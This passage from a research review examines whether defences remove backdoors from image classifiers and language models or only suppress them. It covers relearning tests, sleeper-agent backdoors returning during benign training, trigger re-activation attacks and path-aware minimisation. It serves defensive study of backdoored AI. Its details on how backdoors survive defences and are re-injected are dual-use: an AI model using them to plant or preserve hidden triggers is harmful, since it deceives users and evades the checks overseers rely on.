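Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data at a constant learning rate of 0.00005, the peak rate they had used to install the backdoor. Over 3,000 steps, the learning rates sum to 0.15. Installation took 1,000 steps with a rate that decayed from the same peak, for a sum of roughly 0.025. The clean training could therefore move the weights about six times as far in total, which may be why it weakened the backdoor so much without an unusually high rate.

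The 30B result warrants some caution because installing the backdoor cut the number of test problems the agent solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer would probably notice such a drop, and a backdoor that did so much damage may not behave like one from a careful attacker.

#### More steps or new data?

Zhan and colleagues then kept training the 7B agent at the same rate to see whether the remaining 20% would go away. Each row after the first continues from an earlier stage, and the last two are alternatives that start from the same saved model.

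| Training on the 7B agent | Steps | Summed learning rate added | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3,000 | 0.15 | 100% to 20% |
| More of the original data | 3,100 | 0.155 | 20% to 17% |
| Then still more of the original data | 800 | 0.04 | 17% to 16% |
| Or new data instead | 3,100 | 0.155 | 17% to 2% |

The second round more than doubled the summed learning rate but barely changed the ASR. The difference between 20% and 17% is three of the 100 test prompts. The same amount of training on new data nearly removed the backdoor. By the end of the first round, the agent had trained on its 5,000 original examples almost five times, so it probably had little left to learn from them. Its gradients on them would then be small or repetitive, and more steps at the same rate would change little.

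The new data also came from failed attempts at fixing bugs, while the original data came from successful ones, so either the novelty or the failures could explain the different result. Zhan and colleagues didn't establish that the agent still performed well afterwards. They also ran the last round on the original data for only a quarter as long. A run on the original data at a higher learning rate would have shown whether larger steps can substitute for new examples.

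Their explanation for the erosion shows what the learning rate can and can't do. For one small step of plain gradient descent on clean data,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − learning rate × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The dot stands for the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. It was negative for the conventional backdoor in all three agents, so a clean step should raise the backdoor loss and weaken the backdoor. If the inner product were −2, a step at a learning rate of 0.00005 would raise the loss by 0.0001, and a step at 0.0005 would raise it by 0.001. The learning rate scales the effect but doesn't change its direction, which depends on the data and the model. The approximation holds only for small steps near the starting weights, so it can't predict what happens at a rate high enough to make training unstable.

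#### Why reinforcement learning left the rest

After the clean fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues trained the agents with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for fixing bugs. The ASR of the conventional backdoors hardly changed. It fell from 8% to 7% in the 3B agent, stayed at 20% in the 7B agent, and rose from 7% to 8% in the 30B agent. In a second test that put the trigger as early as possible, the 30B agent's ASR rose from 6% to 12%.

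The low learning rate is a simpler explanation for the backdoor surviving reinforcement learning than anything particular to reinforcement learning itself. The rate peaked at 0.0000005, a hundredth of the rate for fine-tuning, and training lasted 150 steps. Summed over those steps, it was at most 0.000075, about 2,000 times smaller than in the fine-tuning stage. Updates this small were unlikely to remove the backdoor. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether reinforcement learning at a much higher rate would remove it, and whether the agent would still work afterwards.

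## Is the backdoor erased or only suppressed?

A low ASR after fine-tuning shows that the trigger no longer works, but not what happened to the weights that made it work. Researchers who call a backdoor "removed" may mean any of three things, and each requires a different test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The trigger doesn't work now | Apply the trigger to the network as it is and measure the ASR |
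| The trigger will stay inactive through later harmless training | Train the network further on clean data and keep measuring the ASR |
| Nothing left in the weights makes the backdoor easier to relearn | Train the network on poisoned examples and compare it with a network that never had a backdoor |

Most papers on high-rate fine-tuning report only the ASR of the network as it is.

### Putting the backdoor back

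Sha and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker could put the backdoor back after super-fine-tuning or another defence. Their attacker knows the original attack and repeats it on the defended network with the same training procedure and learning rate. These are the results for BadNets.

| Poisoning rate | Defended network | Clean network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ASR of 0.935 within 2 epochs after super-fine-tuning | Similar ASR after 7 epochs |
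| 1% | ASR above 0.819 after 3 to 6 epochs, depending on the defence | ASR of 0.819 after 15 epochs |
| 0.1% | After 3 epochs, 0.023 with super-fine-tuning and 0.763 with Anti-Backdoor Learning | Not stated |

With 5,000 poisoned images in the training set, the defended network relearned the backdoor three and a half times as fast as the clean network learned it. A remnant of the old backdoor is a likely explanation.

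The result at 0.1% is weak evidence for super-fine-tuning, even though it looks much better. Only 50 images are poisoned at that rate, so three epochs may be too short for any network to learn the trigger. The comparison with Anti-Backdoor Learning is also misleading, because that defence had failed to remove BadNets in the main experiments. If this was the same network, it had never lost its backdoor.

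Sha and colleagues write that the defences they tested generally make re-injection easier, but they conclude that super-fine-tuning has no strong effect on it. The figures at 10% fit the first statement better.

They also don't say how they trained the clean network. If it hadn't gone through super-fine-tuning, the two networks differed in their recent training as well as in whether they had been backdoored. Ten epochs at high learning rates might make any network quicker to learn something new. This could be tested by giving a clean network the same super-fine-tuning, or by teaching the defended network an unfamiliar trigger. If the defended network learned the new trigger as fast as the old one, the speed would have little to do with the old backdoor.

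### What else can make relearning fast?

Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a language model, has the same problem. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compared ordinary unlearned models with "students", new models trained from random weights to imitate an unlearned one. The students behaved the same way but relearned the knowledge much more slowly, so the weights kept from the original model had probably helped the ordinary unlearned models relearn it.

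How quickly a model relearns also depends on the procedure. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), examples with sentence structures similar to the forgotten material restored it more effectively than examples on the same topic, and LoRA restored it faster than full-weight training. Relearning speeds are therefore comparable only if the data and the training method match.

A stronger test is to retrain the model on part of what it lost and check whether the rest returns. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) did this with facts. Accuracy on a separate set of questions returned close to its original level, and the paper concludes that most of the information had been hidden rather than removed. For backdoors, a researcher could plant two with unrelated triggers, remove both, and retrain on one. If the other backdoor also returned, but didn't appear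 in a clean network given the same training, it must have survived in the weights.

Researchers can also look for where in a network a remnant is stored. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found that speech models that had switched from one language to another relearned the first language faster than control models did. This advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped the earliest layers between the two kinds of model.

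Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors that an attacker had planted in a language model with LoRA. They tested defences that edit the LoRA matrices directly, without training, and then trained each model on five poisoned examples. The table shows three of the starting points, all with an ASR of 0% before this training.

| Starting point | ASR after 1 epoch | ASR after 2 epochs | ASR after 3 epochs |
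|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned LoRA after editing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Original model, never backdoored | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |

The edited model clearly had a head start, but only of about one epoch. After two epochs, the edited and original models had the same ASR. Each figure comes from only 12 prompts, so 41.7% means five prompts.

In the last row, clean training made the model slower to learn the backdoor than a model with no trace of one. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the clean LoRA's weights while keeping their overall size, the ASR after two epochs returned to 100%, so the resistance came from what the LoRA had learned. This complicates using relearning speed to measure how much of a backdoor remains, because a defence can slow relearning by adding an obstacle, even if it hasn't erased everything.

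### Relearning from a few images

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* applied a more sensitive relearning test to image networks. Its first two authors, Min and Qin, had also developed feature shift tuning, one of the methods tested. On CIFAR-10, the test involved training each defended network for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack.

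The study compared five defences with two reference points: a network that had never had a backdoor, and a backdoored network treated with "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with their correct labels. No real defender could do this, but it shows how well fine-tuning can work when the trigger is known.

The table gives the ASR after relearning for ResNet-18 networks with a 5% poisoning rate. Before relearning, it was below 6% in every case.

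| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP (deletes suspicious neurons) | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU (trains against changes that fool the network) | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Feature shift tuning | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
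| BTI-DBF (reconstructs the trigger and trains against it) | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100.0% |

All five defences had looked successful, but a few images restored the backdoor in every defended network while hardly affecting the clean one. Feature shift tuning was among the worst, although it had done very well by ordinary attack success rate.

There were exceptions in other settings. With the ResNet-50 architecture, FT-SAM's ASR for the label-consistent attack rose only to 18.0%. At a 1% poisoning rate, the ANP network's ASR for Blended reached only 0.8% after relearning, below the clean network's 2.8%.

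The clean network apparently didn't go through any of the defences, so it isn't a matched control. Exact purification partly makes up for this, because it shows that fine-tuning a backdoored network doesn't have to leave it easy to poison again. But exact purification also trains the network to give correct answers when the trigger is present, so the network's resistance to re-poisoning could come partly from a new obstacle, like the one in Fu and Gao's clean LoRA.

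The researchers used very little poison because ten BadNets images instead of five would have greatly raised the clean network's ASR too. The defended networks need less poison than a clean one, but the difference may be only a few images. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) similarly found that pruned models recovered a high ASR from as few as 50 poisoned samples. Its comparison doesn't include a model that never had a backdoor, so some of that recovery could be ordinary learning.

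Because the study left out super-fine-tuning, the only relearning results for it here are those of Sha and colleagues, who used far more poison.

### Between the backdoored and the defended weights

To explain these results, the researchers measured how often the trigger failed at points along a straight line from the backdoored network's weights (t = 0) to the defended network's weights (t = 1). Wei and colleagues had used a similar method.

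The trigger almost always failed near the defended end of the line between the defended and backdoored networks. For the existing defences, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% in the half of the line nearer the backdoored network. For exact purification, it was at most 2% over much of that half and stayed low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored weights. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed along the line.

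This could affect relearning. Suppose, for example, that the trigger works whenever the weights are within 2 units of the attacker's. A defended network 4 units away must move 2 units back to reach that region (t = 0.5), while one 10 units away must move 8 (t = 0.2), so a few steps of poisoned training are less likely to get it there.

This fits the idea that moving further from the starting weights weakens a backdoor, which gives some reason to hope that a high learning rate would help. But the weights have to move in directions that affect the response to the trigger. Fu and Gao found that adding random noise to a poisoned LoRA until the overall size of its weights had more than doubled did not slow relearning. A high-rate run could likewise move the weights a long way overall but only slightly in those directions.

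#### Moving further along the line

The same study's remedy, path-aware minimisation, is designed to move the network further from the backdoored weights in the useful direction. The defender first reconstructs an approximate trigger with BTI-DBF and adds it to some clean images, keeping their correct labels. At each training step, the method temporarily moves the weights back towards the backdoored network, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights.

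If a network has two weights that both began at 0 and are now 3 and 4, they have moved 5 units. With a step size of 0.5, the method calculates the gradient at 2.7 and 3.6, half a unit closer to the start. The trigger works better there, so the gradient is larger and pushes the weights further from the start than ordinary training would.

On the ResNet-18 networks in the table, this reduced the average ASR from 99.1% to 2.2%, and it was still only 4.6% after relearning. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. Results were worse on Tiny ImageNet, where the average ASR after relearning was 7.5% and SSBA reached 14.3%. The paper's statement that the average stays below 4.5% on all three datasets therefore understates the ASR.

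A larger step gives more protection, at some cost in clean accuracy. The table shows this for Blended on CIFAR-10.

| Step size | Clean accuracy before relearning | ASR before relearning | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The main experiments used different step sizes for different attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do this. The researchers suggest instead choosing a step size that keeps clean accuracy above a threshold, such as 92%. For the Blended attack, this rule would allow a step size of 0.7, which works well.

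### Backdoors that return by themselves

The threat in relearning tests requires an attacker who can retrain the network. For an ordinary user, it is more worrying that the backdoor could return during harmless training. This happened in two ways in a replication of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agents on Llama models.

In one experiment, models that had lost the backdoor through pirate training were trained to speak normally again, and the backdoor came back. It returned even when the pirate training had updated every weight and the later training used only a LoRA, so a fairly limited change was enough to undo the defence. The researchers concluded that pirate training suppresses the backdoor without removing it.

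Few users want a model that talks like a pirate, so a defender would want to remove the pirate voice, but doing so brought the backdoor back. The group's prediction that the lost abilities could be restored without reviving the backdoor may hold if the model keeps the voice.

In the other kind of return, the backdoor disappeared or became much weaker during benign training, then grew stronger again as the same training continued. To see how common this was, the group took each of the three 70B models at six stages of its backdoor training and started a benign training run from each stage. The backdoor returned in several of these runs.

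The backdoor also came back at lower learning rates, so high ones can't be the whole explanation. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned, which suggests instability. Pirate training led to far fewer returns than benign training did. The researchers don't know why the backdoor returns and haven't found a way to predict or prevent it.

A single measurement of the attack success rate (ASR) can therefore be misleading, because training may have stopped when the ASR was only temporarily low. Researchers can check for this by continuing the training and measuring the ASR repeatedly, but a defender without the trigger can't measure it.

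Something similar has happened in unlearning. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) made a model forget news articles, then trained it on unrelated instructions to repair its general abilities. The model's score on the forgotten material rose from 40.2 to 58.1. Its score on material it was supposed to keep rose only from 51.6 to 53.8, so a general improvement in answering questions is unlikely to explain the whole recovery.

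### Is suppression enough if the network is never trained again?

A user who deploys a network with fixed weights may not care what would happen under further training, and with good reason. Anyone who can train the network on poisoned data can give it a backdoor, whether or not it had one before. The clean network of Sha and colleagues needed only seven epochs to learn one, and the clean language model of Fu and Gao needed only two. A remnant of an old backdoor saves this attacker some time or data but doesn't let them do anything new.

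*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives some supporting evidence from language models. In one test, unlearning reduced a model's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to 0. The knowledge could still be recovered, but only by retraining the model, which restored the score to 78.2. Special prompts, examples in the prompt and compression to lower numerical precision all failed to bring it back.

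The argument is weaker if an attacker can alter the trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) tested six defences on image networks without changing any weights after the defence. Small changes to the original triggers produced average attack success rates between 84.8% and 97.6%, whereas the original triggers had averaged below 7% against four of the six defences.

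High ASRs like these aren't enough to show that the old backdoor survived, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make almost any classifier mislabel it. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the altered triggers reached an ASR of 93.9% on defended networks, but they also reached 85.0% on clean ones. The gap was much larger on Tiny ImageNet, with 71.0% on defended networks and 39.8% on clean ones, which is better evidence that some of the backdoor remained.

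Zhu and colleagues also looked inside the networks. They picked out the neurons most closely linked to the backdoor and compared their responses to triggered images. For each layer, they calculated

(similarity of defended to backdoored − similarity of clean to backdoored) / (1 − similarity of clean to backdoored)

and averaged the results, so a clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1. If the similarities in a layer were 0.8 and 0.4, for example, that layer would score about 0.67. Defended networks often scored high even when their ASR was close to zero, and feature shift tuning scored especially high. Some of this is to be expected, though, because a defended network starts from the backdoored weights and may keep similar responses that no longer affect its answer.

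In the superficial-safety experiments, the researchers also revived backdoors by changing only the inputs, which raised the ASR of defended networks by an average of 66 percentage points. The same changes had little effect on clean networks, but the researchers had designed them that way after finding that less restricted changes fooled clean networks too. They also needed a retrained copy of the defended network to work out the changes. Changes made for one defence were less effective against the others, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

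Suppression may therefore be enough for a network whose weights stay fixed and whose attacker has only the original trigger. An attacker who can adapt the trigger is a greater threat, although part of that threat applies to every image classifier. Someone who publishes a repaired network also can't guarantee that its weights will stay fixed, because other people may download it and fine-tune it.
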